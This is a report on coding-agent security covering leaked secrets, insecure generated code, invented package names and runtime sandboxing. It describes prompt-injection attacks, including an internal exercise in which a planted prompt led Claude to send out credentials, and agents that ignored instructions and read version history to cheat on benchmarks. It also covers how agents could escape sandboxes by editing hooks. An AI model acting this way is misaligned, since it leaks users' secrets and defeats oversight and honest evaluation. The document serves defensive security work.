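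Short-lived tokens limit the damage when the other measures fail. The broker or identity service issues a token for one task and revokes it when the task ends, or lets it expire after a few minutes. A token found in a log the next day is then useless, but an attacker already on the machine can still use it, because it works for as long as the agent needs it. Most tokens are also bearer secrets, which anyone who holds a copy can use from any computer. *Agent Authenticator* lists this as one of four recurring failures in incidents with coding agents or developer credentials, and proposes tying the agent's credential to a piece of hardware so that a copy won't work elsewhere.

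### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian scans public commits on GitHub and counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before and the largest annual increase it has recorded. Secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105. The company also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid.

The headline increase is roughly in line with GitHub's growth. Public commits rose by 43% in 2025 and active developers by 33%, so the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6% and the number per developer barely changed. Over a longer period, leaks per developer do appear to have risen. According to GitGuardian, the number of leaked secrets has grown by 152% since 2021, while the number of developers has grown by 98%.

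The figure for 2024 is also uncertain. GitGuardian's earlier report counted 23,770,171 secrets for that year, but a 34% increase to 28.65 million in 2025 implies a 2024 total of about 21 million, the number given in SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. Measured against the earlier report's figure, the increase would be about 21%. GitGuardian may have changed its detectors or how it removes duplicates. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* warns that such choices affect any vendor's count, and that a detected string may not be a working key. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a remedy, but an academic study by Meli and colleagues, cited in the same paper, also found large numbers of secrets on public GitHub, many of them valid long after the commit.

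Commits made with Claude Code had a secret-leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. Over the whole year, the rate for AI-assisted code averaged roughly double the baseline. SC Media reported these percentages as shares of commits, but they may be the number of secrets per 100 commits. GitGuardian's chart is headed "Number of secrets per 1000 commits", and 28.65 million secrets in 1.94 billion commits is 1.5 per hundred. If the rate counts secrets, one commit containing fifty keys raises it as much as fifty commits with one key each.

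OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that AI tools "doubled the rate of secret leaks" compared with human developers. The data don't support this claim, because the 1.5% baseline covers all public commits, including those made with AI. The comparison also doesn't show that Claude Code caused the difference. Its users may be newer to programming, or may more often build applications that need several API keys. Their commits may also contain more code, in which case the rate per line could be the same. GitGuardian itself cautions against treating the gap as simply the tool's failure, because developers decide what to accept and publish, and can override a warning.

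A study could separate these explanations by giving the same developers similar tasks with and without an agent, or at least by comparing commits of equal size from similar projects. Until someone does, the figures justify scanning AI-assisted commits with special care, but a company can't tell from them whether banning the tools would reduce its leaks.

Public scans also miss most of what companies write. GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets, presumably because developers feel safer there. GitGuardian can normally scan a private repository only with the owner's consent, so this figure may describe its customers better than companies in general. About 28% of the incidents it recorded began entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and these were 13 percentage points more likely to be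 critical. People paste keys into messages when something breaks and a colleague needs access immediately. An agent connected to a company's chat or ticket system can read those messages too.

### Secrets in agents' logs

Developers often publish the logs of their agent sessions, sometimes so that others can reproduce an experiment. A log contains the visible conversation and, for many models, encrypted blocks of hidden reasoning that the user cannot read. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found a flaw that let outsiders decode these blocks. They collected 6,708 public sessions with Claude, GPT and Gemini models and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model then labeled 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal data in the decoded text. The attack stopped working after the researchers told the providers about it.

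At least one sensitive item appeared in 328 sessions (4.9%). This share includes names and addresses as well as keys, so the share of sessions with a leaked credential is probably lower. Some of the sessions were benchmark runs, which can contain made-up people and data. Real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

Of the 704 private items from real users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the plain text of the log, where a scan before publication could have caught at least some of them. The other 64 did not appear anywhere in the visible chat. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations. In other cases, the user may have cleaned the visible text before publishing it, without knowing that the encrypted part held a copy. Leaks also recurred when users asked the agent to remove private data from a session, because the model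 reread the history and listed in its hidden reasoning the values it had to remove.

The paper describes the keys in one session as live, but the 182 it counts in total may not all have worked. The researchers deleted the secrets as soon as they had labelled and counted them, and some of the keys may have expired long before. The sample also includes only logs that people chose to publish. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets, which is plausible because developers are likely to choose harmless sessions to publish. They recommend removing all reasoning blocks from a log before sharing it if the agent had access to anything private. This is sensible even though the providers have blocked the attack, because anyone who finds another flaw could use it on logs that are already public.

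### Malware that collects keys

Attackers can steal secrets that developers never published. Shai-Hulud is malware that spreads through software packages. When someone installs an infected package, it searches the machine for credentials and uses them to infect other packages. A second wave began on 24 November 2025 and published the stolen data in GitHub repositories that it created with the victims' own tokens. The published data let GitGuardian study the secrets present on 6,943 infected machines. The company found 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies each, so a developer who deletes a key from one file has probably left other copies behind. About 59% of the machines were pipeline runners, the servers that test and release code, and the rest included developers' own computers.

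These totals cover secrets of every kind, so they don't show how many came from coding agents' configuration files. Those files are an easy target because malware running under the developer's account can read whatever the developer can, including any fixed key stored in plain text in an MCP configuration file. Coding agents may also make an infection more likely, since they install packages themselves. A broker that runs elsewhere keeps the stored keys out of the malware's reach, although the malware could still send requests through the broker while it is on the developer's machine.

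### After a leak

Once a key has leaked, the first step is to revoke it at the service that issued it, because cleaning the version history doesn't help if somebody has already copied the key. The owner can then issue a replacement, check the service's records for unfamiliar use, and search for other copies.

Many owners leave leaked credentials active for years. GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% still worked a year later. One reason may be that nobody knows which programs depend on an old key, so revoking it could break something important. Short-lived tokens avoid this problem because they expire automatically.

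Teams with a long list of leaked secrets often deal first with the ones a scanner has confirmed are valid. According to GitGuardian, this approach misses 46% of critical secrets, because no automatic test exists for them. A typical example is the password to an internal database, which an outside scanner can't reach to try the password. It is safer to assume that such a secret works and replace it.

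## Secure defaults in generated code: what controlled tests show

To test whether generated code is secure by default, researchers give models or agents a fixed set of programming tasks without mentioning security, then attack the finished code. A scanner can find leaked keys in public code by their recognisable forms, but a flaw such as a login page that admits the wrong person has no such form.

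AIUC-1 covers these defaults in B010, one of the two requirements that AIUC added in July 2026. Control B010.1 covers secure defaults against common classes of vulnerability, B010.2 covers secure defaults in login and permission code, and B010.3 covers safe choices of dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on.

### One query, written three ways

Suppose a user asks an agent for a page where customers can look up an order by its number. The agent might write this line of Python:

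`db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = {order_id}")`

The line pastes whatever the customer typed into the database command. A customer who types 1042 sees order 1042. An attacker who types `0 OR 1=1` gets every order in the table, because the added condition is always true. The secure default is a parameterised query:

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))`

The database now treats the attacker's text as an order number and finds no such order. Honest customers see the same result with both versions of the code, so both pass an ordinary test.

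The second version still has a hole, since any customer can change 1042 to 1043 and read a stranger's order. Closing it takes another condition:

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND user_id = %s", (order_id, current_user.id))`

B010.1 covers the first repair and B010.2 the second. The first is much easier to make a habit, because a parameterised query is right in practically every program. The second, the ownership condition, depends on who may see what, which the user may never have stated. In a warehouse tool where staff look up everybody's orders, adding that condition would be a mistake.

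OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends checking permissions on every request through one application-wide mechanism, because an attacker needs only one missed check. It also advises developers to deny access by default explicitly in their own code, because a framework's default may change in a later version. GÉANT's *Authentication & Authorization Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* notes that models can reproduce simple tutorials, which leave out the edge cases and layered roles of a real application.

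### How a vendor can produce the default

*The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, divides the available methods into guides, which steer the model before it writes, and sensors, which check the code afterwards. It also separates fixed checks, such as test suites, from checks that rely on a model's judgement.

Training is the earliest opportunity to guide a model toward secure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists methods ranging from fine-tuning a model on selected code changes to rewarding it for secure code during reinforcement learning. Training reaches every customer without any effort on their part, but it only makes the safe pattern more likely. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), a report from the code-security vendor Endor Labs, suggests why ordinary training does little for security. Broken code fails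 a test at once, but vulnerable code runs normally until somebody attacks it, so the model gets little feedback about vulnerabilities.

A vendor can also put security instructions in the system prompt, and a customer can add a rule file to the project. OpenSSF's sample rules include instructions to prefer HTTPS and strong encryption, and to compare session identifiers and password hashes in constant time, because timing differences can reveal a secret. OWASP warns that the agent itself can alter its rule file. Keeping the file under version control lets a colleague review every change, including the agent's.

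The model can ignore instructions of either kind. In Compagna's tests, the prompt told agents not to inspect the project's version history, which contained the correct answer. SWE-Agent, an open-source coding agent, used the history in 163 of 200 tasks when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A model is probably more likely to follow a rule about parameterised queries, since doing so doesn't make the task harder, but it can ignore that rule too. *Anti-patterns and patterns for achieving secure generation of code via AI* advises readers to run from anyone who claims that Cursor rules or an MCP tool can make generated code secure. The warning is fair in that neither can guarantee secure code, but instructions do change what models write.

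A safe template leaves fewer decisions to the model. If a project already contains tested login code, the agent only has to call it. *AI Code Development Security Guardrails*, a checklist from the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, recommends generating services with encryption, security headers and timeouts already configured. The agent can still write its own login code or edit the template, unless the platform locks those files.

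AWS backs its steering documents with Checkov and cfn-nag, two scanners that search cloud configuration for unsafe settings. Scanners are harder to ignore than written instructions because the pipeline can refuse to merge code that fails, provided that the agent can't edit the pipeline. Bishop Fox also wants a documented exemption whenever someone bypasses a check. But scanners mostly match patterns, and a missing ownership condition leaves no obvious pattern to match, as in the second version of the order query, which is correctly parameterised.

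When a scan or test finds a fault, the platform can send it to the agent for repair, but a hasty repair may break the program. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes SecGent, a system that guards against this. Before any code exists, a testing agent writes one test of the requested behaviour and one security test, and the system freezes both. A coding agent then writes the program without seeing the tests. If the program fails a test, the coding agent gets the error messages and tries again, and SecGent keeps a new version only if it does better on one test and no worse on the other. This loop raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by up to 6.7%.

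Human review comes last and is outside the model's control, but its quality depends on the reviewer. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues note that experienced developers are more likely to recognise insecure code, while beginners may lack the skill or confidence to question it. A platform for people who don't program therefore most needs its own templates and scans, because it can rely least on its customers to review the code.

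### Tests on short tasks

According to Wu and colleagues, Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40% of security-relevant completions were vulnerable. Models at that time completed snippets of code. *BaxBench* (2025) tested models on writing entire backends, the server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks combined 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks. Even the leading models among the 11 tested rarely produced backends that were both correct and secure.

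The longest-running vendor test comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode gave 11 new models 80 tasks and no security guidance. GPT-5.5 did best, with code that passed the security check 68% of the time, and six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. The average pass rate over the four rounds of testing so far, which cover more than 100 models, is 56%, compared with 55% in the first report.

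In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a model's size and specialisation made little difference to its pass rate. Models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did somewhat better than the others, at 56% against 51%. The programming language mattered far more, with averages of 63% for Python and 30% for Java.

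The pass rate depended most on the type of vulnerability. Veracode reports pass rates of 83% for SQL injection, the attack on the order query, and 87% for the choice of cryptographic algorithm. The rate was 15% for cross-site scripting, where text from one user runs as a program in another user's browser, and 12% for log injection, where an attacker's text creates false entries in a log. The 56% average therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a test with more database tasks would have given a higher figure for the same models.

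The figure also covers only four languages and four categories of vulnerability. The results describe models running by themselves, without the tools, guardrails or reviewers that surround a commercial agent. Veracode checked that the code was syntactically valid, but valid code may still not do what was asked, and a model that leaves out half of a feature can look safer than one that finishes it.

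### Tests of agents on whole features

Newer benchmarks run agents on real projects and score whether the code works and whether it also resists attack. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called SusVibes, built from 186 feature requests in open-source projects. Each feature was vulnerable when human programmers first implemented it. The benchmark removes the feature, and the agent rewrites it from a description without seeing the security tests.

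SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. About 79% of the working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

Compagna repeated some of these experiments on a 200-task version and then added commercial agents. In the repeat, SWE-Agent with the same model scored 7.5% on security, compared with 10.5% in the original paper, so differences of two or three points between agents mean little. Compagna's team searched each agent's tool calls for signs that it had cheated by copying from the version history, and disregarded results where they found any. In the April 2026 results, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code most often (84.4% of tasks) but scored 7.8% on security. Codex with GPT-5.4 produced working code on fewer tasks (62.6%) but had the highest security score (17.3%).

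Compagna writes that about 83% of the code from even the best agents contains vulnerabilities. For Codex, that figure seems to count solutions that didn't work as vulnerable. Of Codex's working solutions, 72% were insecure.

The April report's conclusion that agents were not getting better at writing safe code now looks too pessimistic. By August 2026, the best security score on the same leaderboard had risen to 29.0% and the median to 14.8%, according to Uvik, a software company. The median in April was 7.8%. Some of the rise may reflect a different selection of agents, but a new selection could raise the best score only if it included a better agent.

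Wu and colleagues published the newest and broadest of these tests in October 2026. Their LSCBench contains 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages, 115 of them from public records and 35 from Java applications that security experts prepared. Each vulnerability becomes three tasks for the agent: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a large part of the project. The specification describes only what the code should do. In one scenario, it covers what a command for mounting storage must achieve but not how to launch the command safely.

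The security tests carry out a real attack on the running program. Earlier tests for many of these vulnerabilities searched the source text instead, and some accepted solutions that merely contained the right comments. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues pasted the lines of the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed the tests. They also removed the version history and cut off network access, which blocks the shortcut that Compagna found.

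Six agents each attempted all 450 tasks once, and their code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of cases. Given that range, roughly 66% to 73% of Claude Fable 5's working solutions were insecure, even though it had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, at 25.1%. The other five agents scored between 16.4% and 24.7% on that measure.

Alibaba's Qwen team helped build the benchmark, and its Qwen3.8-Max model drafted the specifications and was also one of the models tested. Wu and colleagues report that it ranked near the middle and see no sign that it had an advantage. Human experts also reviewed every clause of the specifications.

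| Test | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 186 tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes, 200-task version (Compagna) | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| SusVibes, 200-task version (Compagna) | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| LSCBench, 450 tasks (Wu and colleagues) | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 73.6–91.3% (range of all six agents) | 25.1% | 66–73% |

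The last column is calculated from the two before it. Scores from other papers don't always fit into such a table because they have different denominators. *MACGen* (2026), for example, computes its separate security score only over programs that compile.

Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never guarded against weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as who owns an order. Larger tasks reduced the share of working code but not the share of secure code, and agents that took more turns did not produce safer results. Even the best agent secured only 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three versions of the task, so an agent that writes a safe function may well introduce the same vulnerability when it rebuilds the project around that function.

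Moras reports that Cursor passed the AIUC-1 requirements after two rounds of testing and several thousand scenarios, which covered whether the agent writes secure code by default. The test conditions may explain the apparent conflict with the results above. The certification tests used a typical enterprise configuration with Cursor's rules, hooks (checks that run around an agent's actions) and automatic review, and some scenarios involved openly insecure requests. An agent can probably refuse such a request more easily than it can notice a danger that nobody mentions. The announcement gives no separate score for generated code, so a buyer would have to look for one in the detailed report that Cursor offers through its trust portal.

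### Do the benchmarks exaggerate the risk?

SusVibes and LSCBench consist entirely of tasks with a known trap. LSCBench also ranks candidates from public records by difficulty, favouring fixes that touch many files and lines in large projects, and selects the hardest in each language. Most requests in ordinary work contain no such trap, so a company can't use the scores to estimate what share of its agents' code is insecure. The scores also don't show that people would do better, since a human programmer had already got each of the SusVibes features wrong.

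Scores are much higher on easier tasks. CWEval is a benchmark of 119 short tasks that each need about ten lines of code. Al Mamun and Uddin report that Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced working code on it 94.2% of the time and passed the security tests 87.1% of the time. Sonnet 5.5 is newer than the models in the table, and CWEval has been public long enough that recent models may have trained on it. Still, the gap between these results and those in the table is so wide that the choice of tasks must explain a large part of it.

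However, even rare traps can make a large program likely to contain a vulnerability. If one feature in fifty contains a trap and the agent gets 75% of them wrong, each feature has a 1.5% chance of being vulnerable. An application with 100 independent features then has a chance of 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%, of containing at least one vulnerability. The one-in-fifty rate is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real one, but it would have to be very low for a large application to probably be safe.

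In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked the two agents to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads, search and an administrator's area. The prompts listed the features but left the security choices to the agents. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 exploit tests against the finished code from 12 sessions. *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make* (2026) reports that applications built with the FastAPI framework passed 92–96% of the tests and those built with Next.js passed 73–75%. If every application faced all 33 tests, one to three attacks succeeded against each FastAPI application and eight or nine against each Next.js application.

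The task was typical of what people ask these agents to build, and even the better applications had vulnerabilities. However, there were only twelve sessions, and the researchers chose the exploit tests themselves. The choice of framework affected security more than the choice of agent. FastAPI validates incoming data by default, while Next.js leaves more of the validation to whoever writes the code. This is some of the best evidence for templates, because the safer default worked without the model having to add it.

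The benchmarks also leave out the reviewers and scanners that a careful company would add. A low score is therefore a reason to keep those checks, but it is weak evidence of how secure that company's released software is.

### What security instructions achieve

Agents may overlook security risks that nobody mentions, but mentioning them has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that adding hints about the vulnerability to their feature requests did not solve the problem. On the shorter CWEval tasks, a general security instruction raised Claude Code's security score from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share of working code fell from 94.2% to 88.8%.

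One CWEval task shows how the loss occurs. The model has to store a user's value in a web response header. If the value contains a line break, an attacker can add extra header lines. When given only the task, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model, failed to check for line breaks in all five attempts. When also given security material on the relevant weaknesses, it checked for them but restricted the language setting to a single language. Browsers send lists such as "en-US, en", so the code rejected valid visitors. Four of the five attempts failed this way.

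SecGent tries to avoid such overreactions by giving the model only the guidance the task needs. It starts from 944 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws that the non-profit MITRE maintains. A model first drafts a plausible insecure solution, and SecGent uses the draft to search for the five most relevant entries. The right entry was among the five in 89.1% of tasks, against 47.1% when the search used only the task description. With this guidance and the repair loop, Sonnet 5.5 produced working, secure code in 92.1% of attempts, about 6% better than Claude Code with a security prompt. Al Mamun and Uddin were testing their own system, and short tasks suit it, but the result supports OpenSSF's advice to leave out irrelevant rules.

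Vendors claim larger gains. Cisco reports that its CodeGuard rules raised the share of secure code from 47% to 84%, according to Tessl's *AI Code Security*. SecurityBrief's *The Ultimate Guide to AI Coding* relays a claim by Secure Code Warrior, a training company, that prompt rules cut vulnerabilities by up to 70%. Both companies have products to promote, and "up to" describes the best case. Such claims also need to be read alongside the share of code that still worked, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a program that does nothing would pass every security test.

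A short rule file is still worth having because it takes little effort to write and probably prevents some of the common mistakes. A team that adds one should run its ordinary tests before and after to see whether the rules have broken anything.

### Packages that do not exist

Code can also be insecure because of the packages it imports. A model writes a package name as it writes any other text, one likely token at a time, and without a lookup nothing ensures that the package exists. Invented names tend to sound plausible, often because they combine parts of real ones.

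An attacker can exploit this without touching the victim's project. The attacker repeatedly asks a model common programming questions, notes which invented package names recur, and registers one of them in the public registry with malicious code. The next time a model suggests that name, the installation succeeds, and a coding agent may install the package without anyone looking it up first.

The best-known measurement of invented package names predates coding agents. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) examined 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, and for open models the share was 21.7%. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions, so an attacker can predict which names to register. Today's agents probably leave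 fewer invented names in finished code, since a failed installation produces an error that the agent can read and correct. If an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent doesn't see that error.

Once that has happened, a team depends on the age and download checks or the private registry described earlier. Defra also tells its teams to run software composition analysis, which compares a project's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities. This helps with outdated packages, but the lists may not include a malicious package that appeared yesterday.

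Real packages can become malicious too. In March 2026 someone published version 1.82.8 of litellm, a Python package, with code that collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. Tessl reports that the company FutureSearch discovered it because an agent in Cursor had installed it as a transitive dependency (a package required by another package). litellm would have passed checks on its name, age and popularity. A lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every package, would have kept the new release out until someone chose to update. A minimum age for releases would also have blocked it while it was new, but that rule needs an exception so that it doesn't delay urgent security fixes.

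*The Security Decisions AI Agents Make* reports that Claude Code relies heavily on libraries for security functions, which gives a team more packages to check. Avoiding packages altogether is no solution, because password hashing and encryption are easy to get subtly wrong, and an established library is usually safer than code an agent has just written.

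## Runtime containment: how it is built and what incidents show

The malicious litellm release could collect cloud credentials because it ran with the full access of whoever installed it. Checks on generated code don't limit that access, but runtime containment does, whether a command comes from the model, a package or an attacker's hidden text. The evidence for containment is mostly engineering analysis, vendors' own measurements and incident reports. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of contained and uncontained agents doing ordinary work.

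### Why the limit belongs outside the model

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against its rules and either carries it out or returns an error. This check doesn't depend on the agent's prompt, so no wording in the prompt can change the result. The rules also apply to every program that the first one starts, so an agent can't bypass them by putting a forbidden command in a script.

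Telling a model not to take an action only makes that action less likely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* cites a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. An attacker who plants text on public web pages can easily try many times.

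Some attacks also give the model no sign that anything is wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude to send credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instruction came from the user, whose wishes the model is supposed to follow, so Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and network addresses Claude could access would have prevented the leak.

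The harness can also check commands before it runs them, but this is weaker than a check by the operating system. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness can inspect the command it starts, but not the processes that command starts. For example, a rule that permits Python permits anything a Python script might do. An operating-system sandbox covers all of these processes.

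Limits enforced outside the agent can also fail because the kernel has a bug, the rules are wrong, or a program outside the sandbox can lift them. Engineers can find and repair these ordinary software faults.

### From file permissions to virtual machines

File permissions are the oldest layer. The operating system records which accounts may read or change each file, but an agent running under the developer's account has all the developer's rights. Permissions therefore help only if the agent has its own account, which NVIDIA recommends where possible. A separate account can stop the agent from reading the developer's private keys, but it doesn't restrict network access. It has almost no effect on speed, but the developer has to share the project between two accounts and may have to install some tools twice.

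Process limits cap how much processor time and memory a program can use and how many other programs it can start, which stops a runaway test from freezing the machine. Linux can also filter the requests a program makes to the kernel, which leaves hostile code fewer ways to attack the kernel. A program can stay within both restrictions and still read a key and send it elsewhere, and process limits that are too tight will stop large builds.

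An operating-system sandbox restricts the files and network connections available to a command and everything it starts, even under the developer's own account. Coding agents mostly use Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. These sandboxes start quickly and can block writes outside the project, reads of private files and connections to unapproved addresses. But sandboxed code uses the same kernel as the rest of the machine, so a kernel vulnerability could expose everything. The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability.

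A container gives a program its own set of files, so the developer's home folder is absent unless someone adds it. An operating-system sandbox usually starts with the whole machine and restricts access, so forgetting a rule is more dangerous there than in a container. Ordinary Docker containers still share the host's kernel. gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code on its chat site, handles most kernel requests in a separate program. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but considers it potentially weaker than a virtual machine. Containers take time to start, and a team has to keep their contents up to date.

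A lightweight virtual machine has its own kernel on simulated hardware, so hostile code that takes over this kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. NVIDIA says the extra running time is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. But the agent can still damage whatever the user shares with the virtual machine. Docker's agent sandboxes, which are lightweight virtual machines, give the agent the developer's actual project folder by default. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that changes there appear on the host immediately.

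Virtual machines also make agents harder to monitor, as Anthropic discovered with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The security software that companies run on employees' computers to detect intrusions couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch live. The virtual machine also made Cowork less reliable. Anthropic first ran the entire agent inside it, so the product was unusable when the machine failed to start. Anthropic has since moved the agent's control loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

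Egress control can accompany any of these layers. Usually a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, compares each requested address with a list. Docker's sandboxes block all web traffic that no rule allows. They also block other kinds of connection, including direct queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. A filter that covers only web traffic leaves other ways to send data out. The Balanced policy, described in Docker's *Policies*, already allows a list of package managers, code hosts and common cloud services, so that most builds work without further configuration.

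An egress rule doesn't restrict what an agent can do at an address the rule allows. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the destination's name but does not decrypt the traffic, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, so it can't distinguish a harmless download from an upload of source code.

File limits and egress control depend on each other, so a product that offers only one gives much weaker protection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out login keys, while an agent that can change any file could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

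### One policy applied to three actions

Suppose a team runs its agent in an operating-system sandbox with three rules:

1. Commands may write only inside the project folder, and not to the agent's configuration files there.
2. Commands may not read anything in the developer's home folder except the project.
3. Commands may connect only to the package registry.

The agent first runs the tests, which read the source code, write a report into the project folder and need no network, so they run without interrupting anyone. If a test tries to contact a live payment service, rule 3 blocks it and the test fails. The failure is inconvenient, but it alerts the team that the test depends on a live service.

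Next, the agent installs a package with npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript. Rule 3 allows the download, but the installation may fail because npm keeps downloaded packages in a subfolder of the home folder, where rules 1 and 2 block access. Somebody has to add an exception for that subfolder. Any malicious installation script in the package runs under the same three rules, so it can't read the developer's login keys or contact its author's server, but it can alter the project's source code.

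Finally, a command tries to upload a file to an unapproved address. The proxy refuses the connection, the command returns an error, and the file stays on the machine. The result is the same whether the attempt came from injected text, a malicious package or a mistake by the model.

Two gaps remain. The first is that registries accept package uploads, and rule 3 checks the address but not who owns the receiving account. A private mirror that only serves downloads would close this gap. The second is the project folder. Any code that a malicious package plants there will run with the developer's full access once the developer starts the program outside the sandbox, so someone still has to review the changes first.

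### What NVIDIA and AIUC-1 ask for

In its guidance, NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. The team wants the operating system to enforce the file limits. The guidance draws on the team's experience with attacks and gives no figures for how often each control stopped an attack.

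Configuration files get their own rule because they can contain commands. Many products, for instance, run hooks outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit its hooks can add a command that later runs without the sandbox's limits. A malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA wants agents blocked from changing such files even with the user's approval, so that only a person can change them, by hand.

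For other exceptions, NVIDIA calls for fresh approval every time. A developer may have a good reason to let the agent edit a startup file once, but if the product saves that approval, a later injected instruction can use it to put hostile code in the same file. However, more prompts make people less attentive, so NVIDIA tries to keep them rare by letting the agent work freely inside the project, allowing a few specific operations elsewhere in advance, and blocking the most sensitive files. If a team skips this preparation, asking every time would probably make approvals more careless.

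NVIDIA also recommends limiting how long a sandbox exists. A sandbox kept for months collects old keys, source code from earlier projects and leftover scripts, all of which an intruder could use. The team can create a new sandbox for every task or rebuild it on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. NVIDIA advises starting with no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably through a credential broker.

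AIUC-1 covers containment under B006. The January 2026 wording, as reproduced by LatticeFlow, says a company must restrict an agent to access and actions "consistent with operational context and declared objectives", which could apply equally to a chatbot or a coding agent. In July, AIUC reportedly expanded the optional control B006.3 to cover sandboxing code that the agent runs and scanning configuration files for injected instructions.

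NVIDIA's block on changing configuration files doesn't help if a file was already poisoned when the developer downloaded the repository. Scanning might find the poisoned file, but it can miss an instruction in unfamiliar wording, so a careful vendor would both scan configuration files and block changes to them.

The rest of B006 doesn't rule out weaker methods. Aguardic says its software, which applies policies to tool calls, covers the requirement. If an auditor accepts that, a vendor could satisfy B006 mainly by checking what the agent asks to do. NVIDIA's objection would then apply, because such checks can't track what a program does after it starts. A buyer should therefore ask both whether the vendor meets B006 and which component enforces the limits.

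### What coding agents confine by default

OpenAI's Codex has the strictest defaults of the three main agents that run on a developer's machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox with no network access, where they can write only to the project and temporary folders. Within the project, the version history and Codex's configuration folder are read-only. The cloud version connects to the network while it installs the project's dependencies, then removes any secrets and goes offline before the agent begins work.

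A Codex user can remove the sandbox and all approval prompts with one option, which OpenAI labels "not recommended". OpenAI's internal policy requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, where it can reach expected network destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators at other companies that use Codex can impose the same settings.

Claude Code relies more on judging actions than on confining them. According to Anthropic, terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions. The sandbox is separate, and each developer or the organisation has to turn it on. It then lets shell commands write only to the project and temporary folders, and no network address is approved in advance.

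Even with the sandbox on, commands can by default read nearly the whole computer, including the usual locations of cloud credentials and login keys. Anthropic documents this and explains how to block those folders. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that it supplies.

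Claude Code also falls back to running without a sandbox if a required component is missing, though it shows a warning. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. An administrator can turn off both behaviours and require the sandbox for everyone. However, a developer can still add to the list of commands that run outside it, because Anthropic provides no central lock for that list.

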